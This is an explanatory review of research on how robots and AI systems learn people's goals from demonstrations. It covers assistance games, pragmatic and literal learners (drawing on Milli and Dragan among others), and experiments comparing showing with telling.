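The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by trying every possibility, but larger games are very hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the problem easier by proving that a single planner can choose both players' policies without knowing θ. The planner only needs to track the state and the robot's beliefs. At each step, it picks an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human an action for every possible θ. If each player has four actions and θ has five possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 such rules, and pairing each with one of the robot's four actions gives 4,096 combinations.

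*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to avoid searching through the rules. Because the human knows θ, the planner can calculate the human's best action for each θ directly once it has a plan for the robot. In the example above, this leaves only the robot's four actions to compare. The method also works if the human makes mistakes, as long as the planner knows how the human's choices depend on the value of each action.

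They tested it on a game in which a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. With three possible recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one still took less than half a second.

In one game, the human wants either a sandwich, which needs meat and two portions of bread, or a soup, which needs meat, bread and two portions of tomatoes. On each turn, each player can prepare one ingredient or wait. An efficient human often starts with an ingredient that both recipes need, which leaves the robot unsure which dish the human wants. In the best solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that the human wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have started with the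 tomatoes.

In these simulations, the best pair always prepared the right dish, whereas an efficient human with an IRL robot failed up to half the time. Another simulation suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the human behaves. Pairs succeeded 94% of the time when the human taught and 70% when the human was merely efficient, averaged over robots that expected teaching and robots that didn't. When the human also made random mistakes, the averages were 91% with teaching and 41% without it.

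### Agreeing on what an action means

Waiting can mean "sandwich" only if both players interpret it that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the players can coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ, and acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow an agreed policy. Even two players who respond perfectly to each other may not end up with the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves this with a game in which the human likes or dislikes lava but demonstrates where there isn't any. Several routes are equally good there, so the human could use the choice of route as a code for whether they like lava. But the human gains nothing by using a code the robot doesn't expect, and the robot can't learn about lava from the route unless the human uses a code.

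Codes are also fragile. In another game in the thesis, the human can use actions purely as messages to the robot. This can let the robot learn as well as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if it decodes the messages differently from how the human encoded them.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study whether the players can learn to coordinate. ("Assistance games" is now the more common name for these games.) The players repeat a short game many times, and θ can change between rounds. The human rarely changes policy, and the assistant adapts quickly when that happens. The researchers prove that, over many rounds, the pair will earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage,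 unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false.

This is the first such guarantee from an efficient algorithm. However, the assistant's task is easier in one way because it sees the reward after every round, whereas the robot in the original game has to rely on the human's actions. The human must also follow a particular algorithm. The work is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether people would learn to coordinate like this.

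In some games, the players need no practice. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) use the same series of four roles as Ho and colleagues, from a human who ignores the robot to a robot that expects to be taught. They prove that these four roles are enough to reach a best pair if the reasoning leads to a different action for each goal.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. After two blocks, shape A can be finished only if the next block goes at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants A puts a block at the side, but an efficient human who wants B would do the same half the time. A robot that expects efficiency and initially thought A was 25% likely would now think it was 40% likely, so it would still put the last block on top and build B. Assuming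 a more careful human doesn't help, because both actions are equally efficient for B. A robot that expects teaching can conclude that the human wants A, since someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a game in which the human doesn't need to know how the robot learns, because the robot takes on the work of making the human's behaviour informative. The robot announces its policy before each round, for example by choosing which doors to unlock in a maze. The human sees the result and heads for the target, perhaps with some mistakes. By choosing different doors in later rounds, the robot can find out what the human would do in different mazes. In simulations, it learned the reward function much better than ordinary IRL did.

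### Tests with people

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told the participants that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that didn't. Overall, the pairs did not succeed significantly more often with the student (p = 0.08), but they did when there were five possible recipes. Ten participants preferred the student, although its label may have influenced them.

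Many participants reported behaving similarly with both robots. One said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This fits the theorem, since teaching can also be the best response to a robot that doesn't expect it. But the study had few participants, mostly young men with a technical background, and each game lasted only two turns.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with people so far. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft but can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next actions, then searches through possible sequences of actions to decide what to do.

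Laidlaw and colleagues built a fixed model of the human player and trained the assistant to respond to it, rather than solving for an ideal teacher. They recorded five people building houses, half the time alone and half the time with a human helper, and combined a behaviour-cloning model of these recordings with some planning. After five minutes alone, this model had finished 44% of a house, close to the 42% that real people managed. Models of an efficient player had finished at least 96%, but they predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants.

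This approach doesn't require the player to know how the assistant learns or to agree on a code. But the modeled player no longer plans around what the assistant will learn, which was the original reason to teach. The assistant can therefore benefit from teaching only to the extent that the recorded players happened to teach.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with this assistant, with one that imitated a human expert, and with the human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Breaking a block is also an ordinary step in building the house, so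 we can't tell from the study whether the players meant to teach the assistant by doing so.

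## Whether a machine should assume it is being taught

A machine that learns from people's actions, such as breaking a block in Minecraft, needs some assumption about why they perform them. Assuming that people are teaching helps the machine if they are, but can mislead it if they aren't.

### Robots that expect a lesson

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, argued that robots should expect people to teach them. They used the cooperative game in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. The human is more likely to choose an action the better the pair can expect to do after it, which depends on how the robot will interpret it. The robot uses these probabilities to interpret the action by Bayes' rule. The solution is therefore a rule for how the human acts and a rule for how the robot interprets actions, each suited to the other.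 This requires the human to know roughly what the robot believes, for example from watching what it does.

In one example, a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad, the only one of the two dishes that needs spinach. When the human waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that they want soup. A literal robot doesn't treat the wait as a message and never works this out. The human does the same thing in both versions, so the difference must come from how the robot interprets the wait.

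The researchers also calculated how often a pair would cook the right dish when there were four possible recipes. The human's temperature parameter sets how often the human makes mistakes.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.2 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient human, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Teaching human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

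The advantage is large unless the human makes so many mistakes that neither pair does well. But the two rows differ in both the human and the robot, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the robot's assumption. The "human" was also a program that taught exactly as the robot expected.

### Teaching a simulated robot arm

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, studied a harder task, in which one simulated robot arm teaches another to arrange coloured blocks. Suppose a red and a green block lie close together, a blue block lies further away, and the teacher wants to show that blue belongs next to green. A good teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red. The more obvious demonstration, moving the blue block to the green one, would also put it near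 the red block, so the learner couldn't tell which one it was meant to join.

The teacher learned to make such choices by trial and error. It learned to produce 35 arrangements, including stacks and pyramids, and earned up to 3 points for matching its target. After each success, it used Bayes' rule to infer a goal from its own trajectory, much as a literal learner would, with action probabilities from its own policy. It earned an extra point if the inferred goal was the one it had been pursuing, so it gradually came to favour trajectories that fit only one goal. A second teacher trained without this extra point.

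A simpler game shows the effect clearly. The teacher draws two coloured balls. Drawing orange then pink achieves goals 1 and 2, while drawing pink then orange achieves only goal 1. When demonstrating goal 1, the ordinary teacher used both sequences, but the teacher trained with the extra reward always drew the pink ball first.

With the blocks, the researchers tested both teachers on 500 situations where two goals were easy to confuse. The ordinary teacher produced the same arrangement for both goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the teacher with the extra reward.

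The learner inferred the goal of each demonstration in the same way, using its own policy. The teacher then told it whether it was right, and the learner kept the demonstration for training only if it was right. It also practised by itself. In some runs the learner was "pragmatic", meaning that it earned an extra point whenever it could infer its own goal from its own trajectory. The table gives the results for each pair with 100 and with 1,000 demonstrations per goal.

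| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred correctly (100) | Goals reached (100) | Goals inferred correctly (1,000) | Goals reached (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Ordinary teacher, "pragmatic" learner | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Showing teacher, literal learner | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Showing teacher, "pragmatic" learner | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

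Clearer demonstrations helped both learners. With few demonstrations, the learner's extra reward helped even more, even though the ordinary teacher wasn't trying to be clear. This is possible because the learner is "pragmatic" in an unusual sense. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues did not give it a model of the teacher, so it doesn't assume that anyone is teaching it. The extra reward trains it to act differently for different goals. Since it interprets demonstrations with its own policy, it also becomes better at telling other agents' goals apart.

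The experiment is therefore good evidence for showing, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine should expect to be shown, because no humans took part. The teacher and learner also had the same kind of neural network and training method, so a demonstration that was clear to one was likely to be clear to the other.

When the researchers added behaviour cloning to the learner's training, the learner inferred the right goal only 2% of the time, no better than guessing among 35 goals. They explain that copying the teacher's actions changed the action probabilities the learner uses to infer the goal.

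### When the robot is wrong about the person

Milli and Dragan asked in 2019 what happens when a robot's assumption about the person is false. In the simplest version of their lawn example, nobody walks on forbidden grass, and an ordinary walker crosses allowed grass half the time. After one walk on the pavement, a literal robot that started undecided puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3, while a pragmatic robot puts it at 0.

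If the grass is allowed and the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot is wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden. If the grass is forbidden and the person was teaching, the literal robot's mistake is milder, because it is two-thirds sure of the right answer when it could have been certain.

Later evidence also corrects the literal robot more easily. If the same person crosses the grass the next day, the literal robot concludes at once that crossing is allowed. The pragmatic robot has already given that possibility a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise.

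Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry exists in every game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff. The payoff can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Let U(human, robot) be the average payoff for a pair. Then

U(showing, pragmatic) ≥ U(showing, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pragmatic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

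1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a human who is showing. The literal robot therefore can't do better with that human.
2. A human who is showing has adjusted their behaviour to the literal robot. The proof assumes only that this adjustment doesn't make things worse, so the human can be far from a perfect teacher.
3. The literal robot is by definition the best response to a human who is only doing the task. The pragmatic robot therefore can't do better with that human.

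The second and fourth terms are the mismatched pairs. A literal robot learning from a human who is showing never does worse than a pragmatic robot learning from a human who is only doing.

The block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can put numbers on this. The human places the third block and the robot places the last. Shape A needs both at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants A in a quarter of games, and the robot knows this. The literal robot then always builds B, whereas the pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean A. But a human who wants B and isn't trying to signal anything puts the block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds A. These are the resulting chances of building the right shape:

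| | Human who is showing | Human who is only doing |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |

All four values follow the order in the theorem. The theorem ranks the pairs, but which robot to build depends on how many people teach. In this game, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are showing. Milli and Dragan argue for the literal robot because designers often don't know this proportion, and because the literal robot's performance suffers less if they guess wrong.

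### A test with real demonstrations

The theorem still implies that a pragmatic robot should do at least as well as a literal one when people are teaching. Milli and Dragan tested this on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected with the coloured tiles. Both robots watched the same demonstrations and guessed which of the eight reward functions was true. The pragmatic robot used the 2018 model of showing, in which the demonstrator plans around a literal learner's beliefs. Milli and Dragan gave the model the parameter values that had best reproduced people's demonstrations.

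As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with the Do group than the literal robot was with the Show group. But even with the Show group, who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the expected benefit of a pragmatic robot can disappear with real people. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated demonstrators who followed the model of showing exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate, as expected.

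People who watched the same demonstrations benefited slightly from being told it was a lesson. Perhaps people allow for imperfect teachers in a way that this robot did not.

Milli and Dragan first considered whether some people in the Show group had not really been teaching. The model of doing fitted 89.7% of the Do group better than the model of showing did, but the model of showing was the better fit for only 70.0% of the Show group. Such a mixture might hurt the pragmatic robot more because, according to the theorem, its worst partner is someone who is only doing the task.

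To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated a population in which 70% of demonstrators were showing and the rest were only doing. The pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person switches between showing and doing from one step to the next. An even mixture of the two fitted the Show group best overall. The pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate with simulated demonstrators of this kind. But people seemed to differ a lot in how much they taught, and when the simulation included these differences, accuracy again dropped to 90%.

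These explanations account for only part of the gap, because even at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in other ways that reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. Milli and Dragan don't identify these, and regard such unknown departures as the best reason to prefer a literal robot.

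They found that a model mixing 99% showing with 1% doing fit the Show group far better than the model of showing alone. Such a small change can matter that much only if the original model gave almost no probability to some of the things people did. A robot that expects more from its teacher can likewise be misled more by an ordinary lapse. For example, suppose a pragmatic robot assumes that a teacher will step on blue 98% of the time if it is safe, and never if it is dangerous. If the robot starts out undecided about blue and the teacher forgets to step on it, the robot will assign a 98% probability to blue being dangerous. A literal robot, which assumes that ordinary players step on safe blue only half the time, will assign 67%.

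### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the mixture of showing and doing. This model predicted the Show group's behaviour much better, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate.

They explain this by noting that one model can be better than another at predicting behaviour from a goal but worse at inferring a goal from behaviour. They prove this with a small abstract example, which can be made concrete with nine walks past a lawn. For each walk, the researchers know whether the grass was allowed, and they record whether the walker crossed it, used the pavement beside it or used the one across the road.

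| | Grass | Near pavement | Far pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks when the grass was allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Walks when it was forbidden | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities if allowed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1's probabilities if forbidden | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2's probabilities if forbidden | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Multiplying the probabilities a model gives to the nine walks measures how well it predicts them. The product is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for model 2, so the walks are four times as probable under model 1.

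A robot then uses each model to infer from a walk whether the grass was allowed, starting with both answers equally likely. Under either model, a walk on the grass or the far pavement makes the answer certain, so only the three walks on the near pavement affect the comparison. Under model 1, a walk on the near pavement is equally likely whether the grass was allowed or forbidden, so the robot gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 each time. The product of these probabilities, which Milli and Dragan call the inferential likelihood, is 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, the robot gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3 and "allowed" a probability of 1/3. The grass was forbidden on two of these walks and allowed on one, so the product is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 therefore leads to better inferences, even though it predicts the walks less well.

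The paper raises 2/3 to the third power in the second product, which would make the product about 0.099 and contradict the claim. This appears to be a slip, because only two of the walks contribute a factor of 2/3.

However, the example works only because the robot starts with the wrong probabilities. The grass was forbidden on six of the nine walks, but the robot starts by giving both answers equal probability. Model 2's mistake happens to compensate for this. If the robot started with a probability of 2/3 for "forbidden", model 1 would also reach 4/27, and model 2 would fall to 0.128.

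This can't be what went wrong with the coloured tiles. Everyone there played one round with each of the eight reward functions, so the robots correctly assigned them equal probability.

A model that predicts behavior better can also be worse for inference even when the starting probabilities are correct, as long as both models are imperfect. Suppose people keep to the left 99% of the time, whether or not the grass is allowed. One model includes this habit but treats the choice between grass and pavement as unrelated to the rule. Another includes the effect of the rule but expects people to keep left only half the time. The first model can predict walks better because the habit is so regular, but a robot that uses it will never learn whether the grass is allowed. Similarly, a model of showing might correctly predict most of a player's steps but misjudge the few that distinguish one reward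 function from another.

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could choose the model that infers goals best instead of the one that predicts behaviour best. But this is harder to compute, because the probability of each goal depends on what the model predicts for all the other goals.

### When people are certainly communicating

In program synthesis, where a computer writes a program from examples of what it should do, a pragmatic machine has done better with real people than a literal one. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020) compares a literal synthesiser, which treats all programs that fit the user's examples as equally likely, with a pragmatic one, which also takes into account why the user chose those examples.

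Suppose, for example, that a user wants a program that accepts certain strings of letters, and the only candidates are "any number of a's" and "any letters at all". The user can give either "aaa" or "kqz" as an example, and gives "aaa". Both programs accept it, so the literal synthesiser assigns them equal probability. The pragmatic synthesiser first models how a helpful user would choose an example. A user who wants only a's has to give "aaa", because "kqz" doesn't fit. For a user who wants any letters, "kqz" raises the literal synthesiser's probability for the right program to 100%, while "aaa" leaves it at 50%. If users choose examples in proportion to these probabilities, this user gives "aaa" only a third of the time. By Bayes' rule, the pragmatic synthesiser then assigns a 75% probability to "any number of a's".

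In an online study, people communicated their programs more efficiently to the pragmatic synthesiser. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) notes that this approach lets users give fewer examples and doesn't require training on examples from people.

Milli and Dragan's results don't contradict this. People who give examples to a synthesiser have no other use for them, so they are all showing, and the worst pair in the theorem can't occur. With the coloured tiles, people in the Show group also had a goal to reach, and some of them behaved as if reaching it was their only task. A pragmatic learner is therefore a safer choice when a person has deliberately started a lesson than when the machine is watching someone work.

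### Control over the robot

In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

Their argument starts from a limit on what a literal robot can learn from one action. Suppose an action is one of k equally efficient ways to begin if the human wants A, and one of m if the human wants B. If the robot's initial belief in A is b, then its belief after seeing the action is at most

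m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

In the block-building game, k is 1 and m is 2, so the limit is 2b / (1 + b). If b is less than 1/3, the limit is below one half, and the literal robot builds B whatever the human does, even if the human wants A. With a pragmatic robot, the human can always get either shape by putting the block at the side for A or on top for B.

This advantage is available only to people who know how the robot will interpret the block. In the example above, where the human wants A in a quarter of games, the literal robot fails everyone who wants A. The pragmatic robot fails half of those who want B if they don't realise that their choice is a message. Someone who keeps getting the wrong shape might soon work this out, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulations.

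Their model also sometimes requires the human to respond to very small differences in points. The human chooses the clearer action because it earns slightly more with a literal robot that makes occasional mistakes. If the initial belief in A is 25%, a human who wants B gains about 0.56 points by putting the block on top when the robot's temperature is 1, but only about 0.04 points when it is 0.1. A real person would probably ignore such a small difference, but might still put the block on top for the simpler reason that it rules out A.

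Laidlaw and colleagues did not have to choose between the two assumptions, because their Minecraft assistant learned to respond to a model based largely on recordings of real players. They report that it came to understand pragmatic communication. For example, when a player outlined a house's foundation, the assistant dug out the rest. But marking the edge is also a normal way to start digging a foundation, so a literal learner might have done the same.

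### Language models as learners

Milli and Dragan's robots used one fixed assumption about everyone. A language model might be able to infer from context whether someone is communicating. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models that newer ones have since surpassed.

In the first experiment, two players judged how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in an image. The second player, who had harder images, made a guess and then saw a number from the first player. This number was either advice or the first player's real answer, seen in secret. Language models playing the second role moved their guesses significantly further towards the secretly seen answer than towards the advice, as people had in an earlier study. The models also moved their guesses further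 when the players were cooperating than when they were competing.

So these models distinguished deliberate communication from behaviour they only observed, but they gave the deliberate message less weight. The children who heard "Look, watch this" instead drew stronger conclusions from a deliberate demonstration. Both responses can be reasonable, because an adviser in a competitive game may want to mislead, while an adult showing a child how something works usually doesn't.

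The researchers' second experiment used a model of communication that covers both cases. In it, the speaker values a mixture of the listener's reward and their own:

speaker's value = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

λ measures how helpful the speaker is, from 0 for entirely selfish to 1 for entirely helpful, like the teachers in most models of showing. An ideal listener considers both how helpful the speaker is and what the speaker stands to gain. In short made-up scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the judgements of four leading AI models without extended reasoning correlated with the ideal listener's at 0.79 to 0.91.

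The correlation was far weaker for real sponsorship messages from 300 YouTube videos, ranging from about zero to 0.19. It rose to between 0.03 and 0.31 when the prompt told the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives. The models may be much worse at allowing for motives when these are buried among other details, as they often would be in a recording of someone at work.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) examines language models as teachers rather than learners. Most of them chose what to teach much as an ideal Bayesian teacher would, so a machine that learns from such a model might have more reason to assume it is being taught than one that learns from people. But neither study gave a language model demonstrations of a task and tested whether it learned more by treating them as lessons, so Milli and Dragan's comparison remains untested with language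 models as the learners.

### Helping people to teach

Finally, Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could make robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about teachers. A simple robot might even be easier to teach, because people could more easily predict what it would learn. The second step of their proof shows that a literal robot does at least as well when people adapt their demonstrations to it as when they don't.

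*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) supports helping the teacher, though with a more complicated learner that estimated what its human teacher believed about it and gave feedback to correct mistaken beliefs. People taught it more informatively than they taught simpler learners, and tended to need fewer actions to finish. But many participants said that the ease of teaching depended on their own understanding of how to teach, not on which learner they had. The researchers conclude that they need harder tasks to find out how much such a learner can help.

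## Teachers who misjudge how the learner learns

The models of showing assume that the demonstrator knows how the learner will interpret each action. A real demonstrator has to guess, and may overestimate what the learner knows or sees, or misjudge how the learner reasons. Examples that would have worked if the guess were right can then confuse the learner.

### Good examples for the wrong learner

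In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) devised a task simple enough to model but hard enough for teachers to fail at. A machine lights up whenever blocks B and E are both on it. Three other blocks, A, C and D, have no effect. The researchers explained this rule to 20 adults online and asked each for 3 to 20 examples that would teach it to someone who knew nothing about the machine. Ten learners then studied each teacher's examples, judged which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would light up the machine, and explained how it worked.

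On average, the teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7. But only half of the 200 learners judged at least 30 of the 31 combinations correctly. The other half averaged 71% correct. The researchers interpret this as partial learning because it is well above chance, but someone who always answered "off" would have scored 74%.

In their explanations, 104 of the 200 learners described the rule correctly, and 42 knew that a particular combination was needed but named the wrong one. Another 45 had looked for the wrong kind of rule. Some thought, for example, that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the letters had to form an English word. A teacher who already knows the rule is unlikely to think of excluding these possibilities.

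What a learner can conclude from a demonstration depends on which rules they consider possible. Suppose a teacher shows that B and E together light up the machine, and that neither does alone. If the learner considers only rules about one block, or two blocks joined by "and" or "or", "B and E" is the only rule left. But a learner who considers more complicated rules can't exclude "B, together with either E or C". The teacher could exclude every three-block rule of this kind with two more examples, showing that the machine stays off with all the blocks except E, and with all the blocks except B.

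Aboody and colleagues gave the teachers' real examples to a simulated learner that assumed the teacher was being helpful. When it considered 30 simple rules, it learned the right one from 15 of the 20 teachers. When it considered 120 rules, some of which combined "and" with "or", it learned the right one from only 5. Another simulated learner, which didn't assume the examples were chosen to be helpful, became at least 95% sure of the right rule with 13 teachers when it considered 30 rules and with 2 when it considered 120. The range of rules the learner considered therefore mattered much more than whether it assumed the teacher was being helpful.

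The researchers then gave the same examples to 200 new people, who had first seen how two similar machines worked. Both machines responded to one or more particular blocks. This time 75% of learners explained the rule correctly, and only 7 looked for the wrong kind of rule. Another 39 named the wrong combination, almost the same number as before. Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers had chosen their examples sensibly but had underestimated the range of things a beginner might believe. The extra machines also gave these learners some practice, which may account for part of the improvement.

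In the coloured-tile experiment, by contrast, demonstrators and observers had the same eight possibilities in mind. People may demonstrate a task less effectively when the learner doesn't know what kind of thing there is to learn.

### Showing compared with telling

A teacher can also be wrong about what the learner sees. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested whether this harms demonstrations or explanations more. In their game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects, which was enough time to visit only one of four clusters. Circles earned points, triangles were worth nothing and squares lost points. The colour determined how many points a circle earned or a square lost.

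The learner saw only shapes and colours, while the teacher saw the value of every object. Some teachers could also see the learner's screen. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the round while the learner watched. The analysis covers 164 pairs, and the table gives the learners' average total scores.

| | Teacher saw the shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the values |
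|---|---|---|
| Telling | 100 | 59 |
| Showing | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone and saw only shapes and colours also averaged 59, so advice from teachers who couldn't see what the learner saw didn't improve scores on average. Teachers who could see the learner's screen wrote about features, such as pink circles, that would still be useful in the next round. The others wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was true only of the round that had just finished.

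The demonstrations remained effective partly because the demonstrators relied little on any idea of how the learner learns. Most of them played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone with the values visible. They could have picked up a bad object on purpose to teach the learner something, since the learner knew that the teacher's score didn't count. But the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the imperfect demonstrations.

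This is surprising because people who were showing made many detours with the coloured tiles. The eight-second limit may explain the difference, because it left little time for detours. The best-scoring route was also fairly informative, since it picked up the good objects in a cluster and avoided the bad ones. We therefore can't tell whether these people had stopped trying to show or had decided that good play was the best lesson.

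The demonstrations did convey less detail. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18 points, the learner can't tell that two of them were worth 8 and the third only 2. Sumers and colleagues estimated what each learner valued from the objects they collected in the last three rounds. Learners who watched demonstrations were better at valuing circles in general, but only learners whose teachers could see their screen and write to them gave the right weight to the most valuable colour of circle. Many of these teachers wrote about the best circles immediately and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

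In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used a similar game to find out when telling works better than showing. Each object was now worth plus or minus one point, depending on its colour, its shape and whether it was solid or hollow. The simplest rules used one feature, such as colour. A harder rule might make solid pink and hollow blue objects good and all others bad. After ten rounds, learners said what each of the eight kinds of object was worth.

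In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, telling worked better than showing overall, and its advantage grew as the rules became harder. In the researchers' statistical model, telling multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate ones and 3.6 for the hardest. If demonstrations of an intermediate rule led to correct answers 70% of the time, messages would do so about 84% of the time. There was weak evidence that people who watched demonstrations settled on simpler rules than the true ones.

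The second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the objects' features from half the teachers. This again harmed telling much more than showing. The demonstrators got the highest possible score in 75% of their 1,430 demonstrations, and this proportion didn't vary significantly with what they could see or how hard the rule was.

The participants also rated the game's difficulty. With the intermediate rules, teachers and learners who used language agreed about how hard it was, but demonstrators found the game easy while their learners found it hard. Like the confident teachers of the block machine, the demonstrators could not judge from their own experience whether the lesson was working.

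These experiments favour language because words such as "pink" and "solid" already describe the rules, and the learner can read them without inferring anything. Sumers and colleagues note that the results might differ for physical skills such as sport. The experiments also allowed messages in only one direction, so a learner who didn't understand "top left" couldn't ask what was good about it.

### Demonstrating to a computer

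People may find it even harder to imagine how a machine learns. In *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008) asked 36 adults to sort cards, tie a shoe and solve a small puzzle for three imaginary learners: a man from an Amazonian tribe, a three-year-old, and a computer with a camera and a robotic arm. The participants saw only a picture of each learner, so the learners' behaviour couldn't influence them. They read that all three could learn from watching, and demonstrated without speaking.

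Demonstrators treated the computer as a less social learner. They smiled, pointed and looked at the learner's picture less often for the computer than for the man or the toddler. They also made fewer deliberate mistakes, which they usually accompanied with a shake of the head to show what not to do. They repeated fewer actions too, though the difference between the computer and the man was not quite significant. Demonstrations lasted an average of 42 seconds for the computer, 47 for the man and 52 for the toddler.

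Wrist sensors showed that participants' hands travelled further and stopped more abruptly for the computer. The researchers had expected this, because such movements make it easier to see where one action ends and the next begins. Unexpectedly, the hands also moved faster. Taken together, the changes in movement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Herberg and colleagues suggest that people think a computer can register movements but can't work out the intentions behind them. A smile or a deliberate mistake is useful only to a learner who wonders why the demonstrator did it. The greater speed may have another cause, such as people imitating how they expect a machine to move. The design may also have exaggerated the differences, because everyone demonstrated each task to all three learners in a row and could easily guess that they should vary their demonstrations. In an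 earlier pilot without this arrangement, only 2 of 10 measures differed between demonstrations for a computer and those for a person.

No computer learned from these demonstrations, and how well people adapted them would depend on the learning algorithm. A machine trained by behaviour cloning might copy a deliberate mistake. A literal IRL learner can benefit from repetition, such as players going back and forth over safe tiles. The participants knew only that the computer took in visual information, so they couldn't tell which kind of learner they were teaching.

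### How a robot's responses change the demonstration

A learner's responses give the demonstrator information about how it learns. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) had 59 adults, almost all with no experience of robots, teach eight actions to a humanoid robot. The movement itself was important in half the actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge, while mainly the result was important in the rest, such as hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot tried the action, and the person could then demonstrate it again or move on.

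The researchers had decided in advance whether the robot would copy the whole movement for each action or take the object straight to its final position, so it didn't learn anything from the demonstrations. People gave an average of 1.56 demonstrations when the robot copied the movement and 2.64 when it went straight to the final position. They gave the most, an average of 2.99, when the robot left out an important movement.

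People also tended to repeat actions like hanging up the phone when the robot went straight to the end, although the researchers counted this as a correct response. The paper is inconsistent about whether this difference was significant. The teachers may have cared about details of the movement that the researchers considered incidental. If so, a robot that skips those details on purpose will seem to have misunderstood.

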